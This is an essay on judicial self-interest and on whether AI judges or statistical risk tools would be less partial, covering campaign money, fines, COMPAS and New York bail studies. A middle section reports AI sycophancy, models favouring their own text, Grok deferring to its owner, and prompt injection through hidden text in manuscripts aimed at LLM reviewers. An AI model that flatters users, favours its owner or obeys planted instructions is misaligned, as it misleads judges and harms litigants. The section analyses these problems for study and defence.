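Elections also cost money, and much of it comes from people with an interest in future rulings. Spending on state supreme court races reached a record $157 million across 2023 and 2024, according to Brennan Center figures in Pluribus News' *Supreme Court contests cost more than ever*. The 2025 Wisconsin race that Crawford won cost $115 million alone, according to WisPolitics' *Supreme Court race spending hit $115 million, doubling record*.

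Judges who receive a larger share of their campaign money from business vote for business more often, but this alone does not show that the money changed any votes, because business groups give to candidates who already agree with them. Kang and Shepherd (2026), in *Free to Judge Revisited*, call this selection and distinguish it from biasing, in which a judge leans toward donors to keep their support for the next campaign. They used mandatory retirement ages to separate the two. A justice who will reach retirement age during a term knows from the start that they will not campaign again, so biasing to win re-election should disappear while selection remains.

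One study followed 31 justices in eight states through their last two terms and coded their votes in almost 6,900 cases between a business and either an individual or a government body. While a justice could still run again, each additional percentage point of campaign money from business was associated with a 0.53-point higher probability of voting for the business. In the final term, the figure was 0.45 points, about 15 percent lower. The link did not weaken further as retirement approached, which counts against the idea that age explains the drop.

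This drop is much smaller than the one reported in Kang and Shepherd's 2023 book, *Free to Judge*, which found that money had half to two-thirds less influence on justices in their final term than on other justices who could still run. The new study's estimate is probably more reliable because it compares the same justices before and after they lose their stake in reelection. It implies that most of the association between money and votes remains after justices stop campaigning. Selection can explain this, since donors may help elect justices who lean their way but vote as they sincerely think the law requires. Gratitude to past donors could also contribute.

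Shareholdings give judges a more direct stake in a case. Since 1974, federal law has barred judges from hearing a case in which they, their spouse or their minor children own any interest in a party, however small. A Wall Street Journal investigation, described in ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies...*, found 685 cases in which judges broke this rule. About two-thirds of the judges ruled in favour of their own financial interests on contested motions.

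That proportion means little without a comparison group, because large companies may win most such motions before any judge. Some judges said they had not known about the conflict, and blamed misspelled company names in the screening software or shares that a money manager held for them. A judge who is unaware of owning shares can still break the rule, but those shares can hardly influence the ruling. The federal courts replied that the cases made up less than 0.03 percent of the 2.5 million civil cases filed in the period.

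*Stock Ownership of Federal Judges and its Impact on Corporations* (Knill, Kindelsperger and Ovtchinnikov, 2021) examines a less visible stake, shares in other companies in the litigant's industry. A ruling that exposes one drugmaker to lawsuits, for example, can also lower the value of its competitors. Because courts assign federal trial judges to cases at random, the study could compare judges who held such shares with judges who did not. Those who held shares ruled for the company more often, and awarded plaintiffs less when the company was the defendant. Knill and colleagues also tested whether owning the shares just made judges better informed about the industry, and found that this could not explain the results.

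### Fines, fees and repeat business

The classic American case on a judge's financial stake came from North College Hill, Ohio, a village of 1,104 people. Its mayor, Pugh, also sat as a judge in liquor cases. He fined a man named Tumey $100 for possessing alcohol and ordered him jailed until he paid. Pugh received his court costs only when he convicted. By law, half of every fine went to the state and half to the village, which used the money for repairs and improvements. The court collected more than $20,000 in under eight months. When a majority of voters signed a petition against the court, Pugh answered that he would keep the "Liquor Court" going if the village needed the money.

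In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction by a mayor acting as judge, holding that a defendant does not receive due process before a judge with a direct, personal and substantial financial interest in convicting. A year later, in *Dugan v. Ohio*, the Court held that a mayor who had no executive role and earned the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted was too remote from the fines to be presumed biased. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Court noted that the mayor in *Tumey* had earned $696.35 from his cases on top of his salary. It applied the *Tumey* rule to a mayor who received no such fees, because his village relied on the fines.

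These rulings rest on the temptation a judge faces, and none required proof that the judge had given in to it. Mughan and Singla (2023), in *Police issue more traffic tickets when cities need revenue and they can keep it*, measured what judges do in Indiana's traffic courts. Cities there learn how much property tax they may collect only after they have finished their budgets, and some fall far short. The study used these unplanned shortfalls to examine how judges use their power to suspend the licences of drivers who do not pay their tickets. For each 1 percent increase in a city's revenue need, judges waited three fewer days before suspending a licence. Police also wrote more tickets, but only in cities with their own court, which keep much of the money. The judges' pay did not depend on the tickets, so this is closer to *Monroeville* than to *Tumey*, and it suggests that an institution's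 financial stake can influence judges who have no personal one.

Lawyers shape many results before a judge decides anything, and they have stakes too. The North College Hill ordinance paid the prosecuting lawyer 10 percent of the fine whether or not the defendant pleaded guilty, so a quick plea earned the same percentage as a trial for much less work. Flat fees give defence lawyers a similar incentive. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) studied murder cases in Philadelphia, where about one defendant in five received a public defender and most of the others received a private lawyer whom the court appointed and paid largely by flat fee. Assignment was close to random. The public defenders' clients were 19 percent less likely to be convicted of murder, and their expected time in prison was 24 percent shorter. Fees are only part of the explanation, since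 the public defenders also worked in teams and had more support.

Hourly fees can tempt lawyers to prolong a case. In *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, Helland and Tabarrok (2003) found that cases settled more slowly when lawyers charged by the hour than when they worked for contingency fees, which give the lawyer a share of the winnings and nothing after a loss. But a lawyer on a contingency fee may prefer a quick settlement to a long trial that would bring the client more. Replacing the judge with software would not remove these incentives.

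Arbitrators earn fees from cases, and the parties or their lawyers usually help choose who gets them. A company that arbitrates often can learn which arbitrators favour it, an advantage that a customer with a single dispute lacks. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) examined about 9,000 disputes between US investors and their brokers. Both sides received the same randomly generated list of arbitrators and could reject some of them, yet arbitrators with a record of favouring the industry were 40 percent more likely to be selected than those who favoured consumers. As with campaign donors, this is clearer evidence of selection than of arbitrators changing awards to win repeat business, though arbitrators who want more work can see that a record of favouring the industry attracts it.

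### The argument that a machine has no stake

The case for machines on this point has a simple form:

1. A personal stake in the result distorts a decision-maker's judgment.
2. A machine has no salary, career or party.
3. A machine therefore lacks this source of partiality.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an appeal in a war crimes case. They reasoned that if language models performed like human judges, there might be grounds for optimism about cheap and tireless adjudicators without "ideological biases, careerist instincts, and other human limitations". This was their reason for running the experiment, and after seeing the results they judged that the model was not yet ready to replace judges.

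The first premise is true on average, but the effects above vary widely between places, and most are modest. An electoral cycle adds a few months to a sentence in some states and has no measurable effect in others. By comparison, two asylum judges in the same building can disagree on most similar claims. Removing only self-interest would leave most of the inconsistency between human decisions, although a machine might remove that too by applying one standard.

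There are also simpler ways to remove a stake in the outcome. Kang and Shepherd propose a single long term for state supreme court justices, and Mughan and Singla suggest limiting cities' access to ticket revenue. Anyone arguing for machines therefore has to show that they do better than a salaried judge who never faces re-election, because doing better than Mayor Pugh is too easy a test.

The second premise is true of the software itself, but people build it, buy it, adjust its settings and write the documents it processes. Most objections to the argument start from these people's interests.

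### Interests of builders and buyers

A risk tool has no career to protect, but its buyer can change its recommendations to serve a policy without changing its predictions. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help decide whether to detain people during deportation proceedings. In 2018, Reuters reported that the agency had altered the tool so that it could no longer recommend release. The New York Civil Liberties Union, which challenged detentions by ICE's New York office in *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), said that the office had released about 47 percent of the people the tool classed as low risk before the change, and 3 percent afterward.

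Self-interest can also enter through the data. A model trained on past sentences in Washington State will learn from some that judges lengthened because an election was near. If its inputs don't include the date of the next election, it won't reproduce the election cycle, but it may spread the extra severity over all defendants. Similarly, a driver's record of tickets in Indiana depends partly on the finances of the city where the driver was stopped. An AI arbitrator trained on past awards would inherit any bias that human arbitrators had developed to attract repeat business.

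A model's builders choose its objective, the quantity that training increases or decreases. A company that sells language models wants customers to come back, so it may be tempted to train for user approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively agreeable. The company explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Its commercial interest had thus changed the model's answers, though no one had intended to make the model dishonest.

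### Flattery, self-preference and planted text

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants, which sometimes abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. Training was part of the cause, because the people who rated answers sometimes preferred a well-written flattering one to a correct one. Newer models have also been sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 models on questions about personal conduct and found that they approved of users' actions 50 percent more often than people did.

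Neither experiment used court files, but the same problem could arise in court. A judge who tells a model how she is inclined to rule, and then asks it to check her reasoning, may receive agreement that looks like a second opinion. Her own stake in the decision can then influence the model's answer. For example, an elected judge who wants to deny bail can get well-written reasons for doing so, even though the software has no stake in the election.

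Models may also favour text that they or other models wrote. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models rated their own summaries above those of other models and of people, even where human raters saw no difference in quality. The effect was stronger in models better at recognising their own writing. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between items, such as products or scientific papers, where one was described by a person and the other by a language model. The models picked the item with the machine-written description more often than human participants did. If the same holds for legal briefs, a litigant who writes without AI would be at a disadvantage unrelated to the merits. Courts could test this by having a model rewrite a brief without changing its arguments and checking whether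 the ruling changes.

There is less evidence that models favour their developers, and most of it comes from individual incidents. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering questions on contested political topics. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and changed the model's instructions. This episode doesn't show how common such favouritism is, but it does show that a model can defer to its owner without an explicit instruction. A court could reduce the risk by not using a company's model in cases where that company or a competitor is a party.

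The parties have the most obvious interest, and they write much of what the model processes. A language model receives both its instructions and its documents as text, so it can wrongly treat a sentence in a document as an instruction, a weakness called prompt injection. Academic authors have already tried to exploit it, targeting reviewers who might have a language model do the review. Nikkei Asia reported in July 2025 that 17 research manuscripts contained hidden instructions, such as a request for only a positive review, in white or tiny type that a human reader would miss.

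Lawyers have always written to persuade, but an opponent who can answer an argument on the page cannot answer a line that only the software detects. A court can remove invisible text before the model processes a document, which would stop the crudest attacks. A party could still privately test hundreds of visible phrasings on the same model and file the one that wins most often.

### Errors without a stake, and how to test for them

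A machine with no stake in a case can still be partial, even if every builder, buyer and litigant behaves perfectly. The German lawyers who gave longer sentences after a high roll of the dice had no stake in the outcome either. Language models have comparable weaknesses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers on 29 tasks, 50 times for each pair. On average, 13.6 percent of the choices differed from the model's own majority verdict, although the answers had not changed. One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the answer labelled as first on 72 percent of the tasks. Rewording the question without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

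These models were already old and the answers were deliberately close in quality, so the figures probably exaggerate how unstable a current model would be in an ordinary case. But parties most need a judge in close cases. None of the tasks was a legal dispute.

Defenders of machines can fairly reply that anyone with access to a model can test it in a way no human judge would allow. They can change one fact, such as the defendant's name, run the case again and compare the rulings. The model keeps no memory of the first version, so the repetition can't reveal what the researcher hopes to find. With human judges, researchers have to wait for an election or a retirement to change the judge's stake, and then argue about what else changed at the same time.

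The test still needs many runs if the model's rulings vary. Suppose it rules for the defendant with probability *p*₁ in the original case and *p*₂ in the altered one, and a researcher runs each version *n* times. The standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If both probabilities are near one half, 100 runs of each version give a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the researcher could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. With 1,000 runs, the threshold falls to between 4 and 5 points. That many runs would be impossible with human judges but may cost very little with software. Yagubyan found that 11 runs were enough, on average, for a majority vote to match the 50-run verdict 95 percent of the time. Eleven runs make a single verdict more stable but are far too few to detect a small bias.

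Posner and Saran's experiment shows the strength and limits of such testing. They varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was, although sympathy was legally irrelevant. When they told GPT-4o to act as an appeal judge, sympathy had no detectable effect. When they asked it to evaluate the lower court's decision as a legal scholar, it was more likely to endorse the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic, whereas human judges in the original experiment had tended to favour the sympathetic defendant. The model's written reasons did not mention sympathy in either case, so nobody could have discovered the effect by reading them.

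A model that passes a test under one set of instructions may therefore fail under another. A court would have to test the exact version and wording it uses, and repeat the test after every update. A test can also change two facts at once. In Posner and Saran's experiment, the sympathetic defendant was a remorseful Croat and the unsympathetic one a defiant Serb, so the experiment cannot show whether the model responded to remorse or to nationality. Researchers can also only vary the facts they think of, so a vendor with something to hide has an advantage over an outside tester.

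A flaw in a model, however, repeats in every case where it is relevant. Judges face re-election in different years and hold different shares, so their interests at least partly offset one another across a court, though this does not help the individual defendant. If a model is 3 percentage points too harsh on some group and decides 100,000 of that group's cases, about 3,000 people will receive a result that is too harsh. An appeal to a second court would not help if that court used the same model. A litigant who discovered a phrase that swayed the model could use it wherever the model was used.

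Human errors can be correlated too. Most of New York City's bail judges contributed to the racial disparity there, and they could not all be corrected at once, as a model can. If a court kept the case files and the original version of the model, it can also rerun old cases after the repair to find the people the model wronged. A shared flaw therefore does the most damage when nobody is looking for it, so regular testing by someone independent of the vendor and the court matters more than the fact that a machine earns no salary.

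## Judges compared with statistical risk tools

A court needs evidence that a risk tool predicts better than its judges before it lets the tool correct them. The comparison is difficult because judges' decisions determine which outcomes can be observed, and because judges may have aims that the tool ignores. The most thorough comparisons use bail hearings in New York City, where a prediction model built for research did much better than the judges. Courts use simpler tools, which have a weaker record.

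### How a risk tool is built

The builder of a risk tool starts with records of past defendants and chooses an outcome to predict, the facts to use as inputs, and how heavily to count each kind of error. A statistical procedure then finds the input weights that give the smallest total error. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the procedure for the PSA was apparently logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no event, and the developers rounded the results into points. The designers of COMPAS relied more on their own judgment, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not count it as machine learning.

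Partiality can enter through the outcome a tool is built to predict, because a tool that predicts arrests partly predicts police behaviour. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest predicting arrests for serious offences, where officers have less discretion, or predicting convictions. Both remedies give the tool fewer events to learn from, and convictions depend on prosecutors and juries, who may be biased too.

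The inputs can also carry information about race even when the builder leaves race out. Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white defendants, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, and younger people are more likely to be rearrested. A tool that uses age will therefore give Black defendants higher scores on average. This is not necessarily an error, since age does predict rearrest, but it means that removing race is not enough to make a tool neutral. Removing everything that correlates with race would leave little to predict from.

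Finally, someone has to choose the threshold. New York City's old pretrial tool, in use since 2003, recommended release for 32 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants. In November 2019 the city replaced it with the tool that Ludwig and Mullainathan helped develop, which recommended release for 83.9 percent of Black and 83.5 percent of white defendants. The increase depended on the new thresholds, which the city government chose after estimating how many more people judges could release without more of them missing court. (Judges who had the new recommendations still favoured white defendants by about 3 percentage points.)

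### How accurate the tools are

The obvious measure of a tool's performance is the share of its predictions that come true, but this can mislead. If only 5 percent of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts "no" for everyone is right 95 percent of the time and useless. Researchers usually report the area under the curve, or AUC, instead. Pick at random one person who reoffended, with score *S*₁, and one who did not, with score *S*₀. Then

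$$\text{AUC} = P(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_1 = S_0)$$

The AUC is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 puts such a pair in the right order 7 times out of 10.

The systematic reviews that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise put typical tools at or somewhat below that level. The six pretrial tools mentioned earlier scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Nine tools used in sentencing scored between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people, and scores in smaller studies ranged more widely. An older analysis of 68 studies from 13 countries found average scores of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. These tools predict risk better than chance, but they still rank many pairs of people in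 the wrong order.

A tool can have a good AUC even if its probabilities are wrong. If it doubled everyone's estimated risk, the order of defendants and the AUC would stay the same, but a judge who relied on the numbers would jail far too many people. Few validation studies report whether a tool is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 10 percent of people with a predicted risk of 10 percent reoffend.

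The AUC also does not show whether a tool could improve on a judge. Even an excellent tool could add nothing if judges already ranked defendants perfectly, while a poor one would help if they released people at random.

Judges rarely write down their predictions, so there is little direct evidence of how well they rank defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe one exception, in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. The correlation between these predictions and what the defendants did over the next 20 years was about 0.2. If roughly half the defendants reoffended and the predictions followed a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61, slightly below the range for pretrial tools. But the judges made their predictions in 1977 and 1978, and the sentences they imposed may have changed what the defendants later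 did.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. This means that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the tool treated both groups equally because a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for each.

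Both claims can be true of the same tool. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60 percent of those rated "high" reoffend and 20 percent of those rated "low" do. Each label then corresponds to the same risk in both groups. But half of Group A reoffends, compared with 30 percent of Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 750 | 250 |
| … and reoffend | 450 | 150 |
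| … and do not reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| Rated low | 250 | 750 |
| … and reoffend | 50 | 150 |
| … and do not reoffend | 200 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 300 of 500 = 60% | 100 of 700 = 14% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low | 50 of 500 = 10% | 150 of 300 = 50% |

The tool's false alarms and its misses both favour Group B. Among people who would never have reoffended, it rates 60 percent of Group A as high risk, compared with 14 percent of Group B. It also misses half of Group B's reoffenders and a tenth of Group A's.

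The gap follows from the base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. Let *p* be the base rate, and let *H* and *L* be the shares of people rated high and low who reoffend. The share *h* of the group that the tool rates high, and the false positive rate, must then be

$$h = \frac{p - L}{H - L} \qquad\qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{h\,(1-H)}{1-p}$$

A higher base rate raises *h*, so more people receive a high rating, and 40 percent of those ratings are wrong. It also lowers 1 − *p*, the share of the group that does not reoffend, so the wrong ratings affect a larger proportion of those people.

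The builder could make the false positive rates equal, but the labels would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. To bring Group A's rate down to 14 percent, the builder would have to relabel about 570 of its 750 high-rated people as "low", although 60 percent of them will reoffend. A low rating would then mean a 48 percent chance of reoffending in Group A and a 20 percent chance in Group B. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite mathematical proofs that no method of prediction can avoid this conflict when base rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly. The proofs also apply to judges. An unaided judge who was equally right about both groups would produce the same gap in false positive rates, but there would be no score to analyse.

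A judge who uses a risk score needs it to mean the same thing for everyone, or she will apply different standards without knowing it. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble cares more about the chance of being wrongly labelled high risk. Mathematics cannot settle which measure a court should prefer, but it does show that a higher false positive rate for one group does not by itself prove that the tool weighs the evidence about that group incorrectly.

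Equal calibration does not prove that the tool is fair either, because the base rates may come from biased records. Suppose the "reoffenders" in the example are people the police rearrested, and one in five rearrests in Group A, but none in Group B, is of an innocent person. If the mistakes are spread evenly, only 48 percent of Group A's high-rated people committed a new offence, compared with 60 percent in Group B, even though the score looks perfectly calibrated in the records.

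Some tools also fail the calibration test on their own records. Ludwig and Mullainathan report calibration problems by gender in COMPAS and by race in Kentucky's use of the PSA. The PSA's errors sometimes favoured white defendants and sometimes Black defendants. These checks are incomplete because they cover only people whom a judge released.

### Selective labels and omitted aims

Any comparison of judges and risk tools faces the selective labels problem, because researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. If a tool recommends jailing someone whom the judge released, researchers can look up what that person did, but they have no such record when the tool recommends releasing someone whom the judge jailed. They could assume that the jailed person would have behaved like released people with the same age, charge and record, but the judge may have had a good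 reason to treat this person differently. For example, if young defendants with gang tattoos are riskier and judges jail all of them, but tattoos aren't in the records, then estimates based on released young defendants will understate the risk of the jailed ones.

Random assignment of cases helps with this problem. Arnold and colleagues used it to estimate how defendants would behave if a judge released them all.

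Although judges jail some defendants, researchers can compare judges with a statistical model without guessing what those defendants would have done if released. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court. A strict judge with similar cases releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. A researcher uses a model to pick the 10 defendants with the highest predicted risk from the 90 the lenient judge released. If 7 of those 10 missed court, jailing all 10 would have left 80 released defendants, of whom 11 missed court, compared with 15 for the strict judge. The researcher knows every outcome in this calculation because all of these defendants were released. The comparison assumes that the lenient judge was not unusually good at choosing the 10 people she jailed, since the model's result also benefits from her choices.

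Comparing judges with risk tools is also difficult because a judge may care about more than the outcome the tool predicts. Economists call this problem omitted payoff bias. For example, using a tool could reduce missed court dates but lead to more violent crime or more minority defendants in jail. If the comparison counted only missed court dates, a judge who had avoided those results would wrongly seem to have predicted badly.

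Comparing judges with statistical risk tools is hardest in sentencing, where risk is only one of several lawful considerations. Bail decisions allow a better comparison because the law narrows the question to risk.

### The New York simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the best-known study of its kind, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared a model with New York City's bail judges and tried to deal with both obstacles. An earlier version (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) has nearly identical main results and describes each step in detail.

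The study started with all 1.46 million arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. About 758,000 of these cases led to a decision on pretrial release. Judges released 73.6 percent of the defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released missed a court date. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of missing court. The study therefore calls missed court dates "crime" in its New York results, so the widely quoted fall in crime is mainly a fall in missed court dates.

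The researchers set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check and divided the rest at random, using 80 percent to train the model and 20 percent to test it. The model consisted of boosted decision trees and used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race or ethnicity. The researchers chose how complex the trees should be by trying different settings on part of the training data and keeping those that predicted best on the rest. The model's AUC was 0.707, which is within the usual range for pretrial tools, although AUCs from different populations are not strictly comparable.

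The judges' decisions differed most from the model's predictions among the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5 percent of defendants in the top 1 percent of predicted risk of missing court. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed court and 62.7 percent were arrested again, which suggests that the judges were not picking out the safer defendants in this group.

A judge might also release high-risk people knowingly, because she thinks jail is worse than a missed court date. To test this explanation, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into five groups by leniency. If judges ranked defendants as the model did and differed only in strictness, a stricter judge would jail the riskiest people whom a lenient judge released. The second most lenient group had a release rate 6.6 percentage points lower than the most lenient group, a difference it could have produced by jailing people from the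 riskiest 12 percent alone. Only a third of its additional detentions came from that 12 percent, and the rest were spread across defendants with lower predicted risk.

Extra detentions by the second group of judges reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent compared with the most lenient group. Jailing the same number of defendants in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1 percent. Selecting defendants this way could also have matched the judges' reduction by raising the detention rate 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6. On average across the four stricter groups, it would have taken fewer than half as many additional detentions to achieve the same reduction.

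Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the most lenient judges were unusually good at deciding whom to jail, which could have explained the model's apparent advantage. If they were, the people they released should have been safer than similar-looking people released by stricter judges. The researchers trained a separate model only on defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, and used it to predict how the stricter judges' released defendants would behave. Its predictions were about right, which is evidence against a special skill among the lenient judges.

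The main figures come from a broader simulation, in which the model ranks every defendant and the court releases them in order of risk, lowest first. The court could jail the same number of people and have 24.7 percent fewer missed court dates, or jail 41.9 percent fewer people with no change in missed court dates. That would mean about 3 fewer missed court dates per 100 defendants, or about 15 in every 100 defendants jailed instead of 26.

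This simulation releases people whom judges had jailed, so it has to estimate how they would have behaved. It bases the estimate on similar defendants whom judges had released. The most pessimistic test of that estimate assumes that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court if released. The fall in missed court dates would then be about 14 percent, and the fall in jailing about 19 percent. The headline figures may therefore be too high, but information that only the judges had would have to be implausibly good to erase the gains.

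Kleinberg and colleagues also considered aims judges may have besides preventing missed court dates. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would have reduced rearrests by 11.1 percent and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 percent, so the model did not achieve its gains by releasing more dangerous people. But the records had no information on jobs or family, and a judge may release a parent to keep a household together even if the law says to consider only risk.

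Kleinberg and colleagues draw indirect evidence on this point from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, which gave statistical guidelines to 8 of 16 judges. Those judges' decisions moved closer to the guidelines, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already pursuing their aims well would have ignored the advice. This evidence is weak because judges may follow a guideline to protect themselves from blame, as some elected judges seem to do just before an election.

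The same method gave smaller gains in records of about 151,000 felony defendants from 40 large US counties between 1990 and 2009. It reduced the combined rate of missed court dates and rearrests by 18.8 percent with jailing held constant, or reduced jailing by 24.5 percent with that combined rate held constant. Those records did not identify the judges, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison between lenient and strict judges.

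### Race in the simulation

Kleinberg and colleagues report that a court could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities, although the basic model did not do this on its own. Racial or ethnic minorities made up about 82 percent of all defendants, 88.9 percent of those jailed under the judges' decisions, and 90.1 percent of those jailed under the model's ranking. The slight increase from the judges' figure to the model's may be due to chance.

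The reduction required an additional rule. In one version, the researchers ranked defendants by risk within each racial and ethnic group and stopped jailing Black or Hispanic defendants once their numbers reached those under the judges. This barely reduced accuracy. A stricter version limited each minority's share of the jail population to its share of all defendants. Missed court dates still fell by 23.0 percent, compared with 24.7 percent without the rule, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), a digest of the study for policymakers.

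This is good evidence that fairness need not reduce accuracy much, at least when fairness is measured by who ends up in jail. But the rule can lead a court to jail a white defendant and release a Black defendant with the same predicted risk. Supporters can reply that the Black defendant's record probably overstates the danger if police arrest Black residents more readily. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that discrimination law, which lawmakers designed for human decision-makers, currently forbids some design choices that could make a tool fairer. A court that adopted the model without the rule should not expect it to reduce disparities.

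### A model of the judges beats the judges

The most revealing part of the study concerns a different model. Kleinberg and colleagues trained it to predict what judges would decide, using the same recorded facts and no information about how defendants later behaved. For each defendant, it estimated the probability that a judge would order release:

$$\widehat{J}(X) = P(\text{release} \mid X)$$

The model uses only the recorded facts *X*, while a real judge's decision also depends on private information *U* and irrelevant cues *ε*. The model therefore reproduces how judges usually treat defendants with a given record and omits anything specific to the hearing. If private information helps judges more than irrelevant cues hurt them, real judges should do better than the model.

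Judges' actual decisions reduced missed court dates less than copying their usual behaviour would have. A simulation started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released, then jailed additional defendants in the order in which judges would usually jail them. When it matched the 6.6 percentage points of additional detention imposed by the second most lenient group, missed court dates would have fallen by 13.4 percent, compared with 9.9 percent under the judges' actual decisions. Overall, copying the judges' usual behaviour achieved about half the improvement of the model that predicted risk.

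A model that imitates many judges might outperform them simply because it averages out their individual mistakes. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues built separate models of individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. Each model also did better than the judge's actual decisions, so a judge's general policy was better than her departures from it.

This result helps explain why more information does not necessarily make judges better at predicting. Many of the departures must have come from demeanour, mood or some striking detail that was less informative than the judge thought. Decisions varied most for the highest-risk defendants, even though extreme cases might seem the easiest. But the finding is an average over thousands of hearings, so a judge may still hear something decisive in one of them. Elsewhere, some judges do improve on a tool when they override it.

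### A test with weaker assumptions

The New York judges may have wanted something the model did not measure. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) reanalysed the same city's data using a test, developed by Rambachan, that allows for this possibility. The test classifies a judge as making systematic mistakes only if no set of preferences and no private information could make the judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions.

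A judge who predicts accurately releases people whose risk is below some threshold and jails those above it. She may use different thresholds for, say, older and younger defendants. Within each such group, the researchers sort defendants into ten bands by predicted risk, using a model trained on other judges' cases. For some threshold *τ*, it must then be true that

$$P(\text{miss court} \mid \text{released},\, d) \;\le\; \tau \;\le\; P(\text{miss court} \mid \text{jailed},\, d')$$

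for every pair of risk bands *d* and *d*′. Private information cannot excuse a violation. Whatever the judge knows, everyone she releases should have a risk below her threshold once she takes that knowledge into account, so their average risk should be below it too.

Suppose 45 percent of the people a judge releases from the top risk band miss court, while at most 35 percent of those she jails from a low band would have done so. No single risk threshold is consistent with both decisions, because she is jailing people who are less likely to miss court than some she releases. This is true even if she had good reasons in many individual cases.

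Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the 35 percent in this example is an upper limit, calculated from the decisions of more lenient judges. In the low band, lenient judges might release 95 of 100 defendants, of whom 10 miss court. Even if all 5 they jailed would also have missed court, the total is at most 15 in 100. If the stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants and 8 miss court, then at most 7 of the 20 she jails would have missed court, which is 35 percent.

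Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who together heard roughly 243,000. At least 5 of the 25 (20 percent) made systematic mistakes. These judges underreacted to risk, treating defendants with low and high predicted risk too much alike. The result held whether the researchers kept thresholds constant or let them vary by race, by race and age, or by race and whether the charge was a felony.

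The estimate is a minimum, so the other 80 percent did not necessarily predict well. A judge can pass the test because she decided well or because the bounds on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released are too wide to reveal her mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their model did better than each of the 25 busiest judges in their test data. The difference between the two findings shows how much the stronger one depends on assumptions about what judges want and how jailed defendants would have behaved.

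Even under the weaker assumptions, the test requires that factors outside the permitted list, such as family circumstances, affect the judge's decision only by changing her estimate of risk. If she avoids jailing parents for their children's sake, and parents in her court also miss more hearings, the test could misclassify her compassion as bad prediction. Canay and colleagues raised much the same objection to the outcome test for racial bias. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges may set bail. Rambachan and Ludwig do not claim that the results describe the city's courts since then.

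### Experiments with lay forecasters

Experiments avoid the problem of missing outcomes by giving people and algorithms the same past cases with known results. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that people with little or no criminal justice expertise were as accurate and as fair as COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts had used in sentencing. A simple formula using only age and number of prior convictions did nearly as well. These results reflected badly on COMPAS, and many readers took them as evidence that algorithms could not improve on people.

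Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got almost the same result under similar conditions. But the algorithms outperformed participants on three other sets of cases. The algorithms' advantage was larger when participants did not learn after each prediction whether they had been right. The algorithms also outperformed participants when both had more information about each defendant.

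Feedback matters because it teaches people how common reoffending is among the cases in front of them. Judges get much less of it. They never learn how a jailed defendant would have behaved, and may not hear about many of those they release. The condition without feedback, which favoured the algorithms more, is therefore closer to a courtroom. The finding about richer facts also fits the New York evidence that more information does not reliably improve human predictions.

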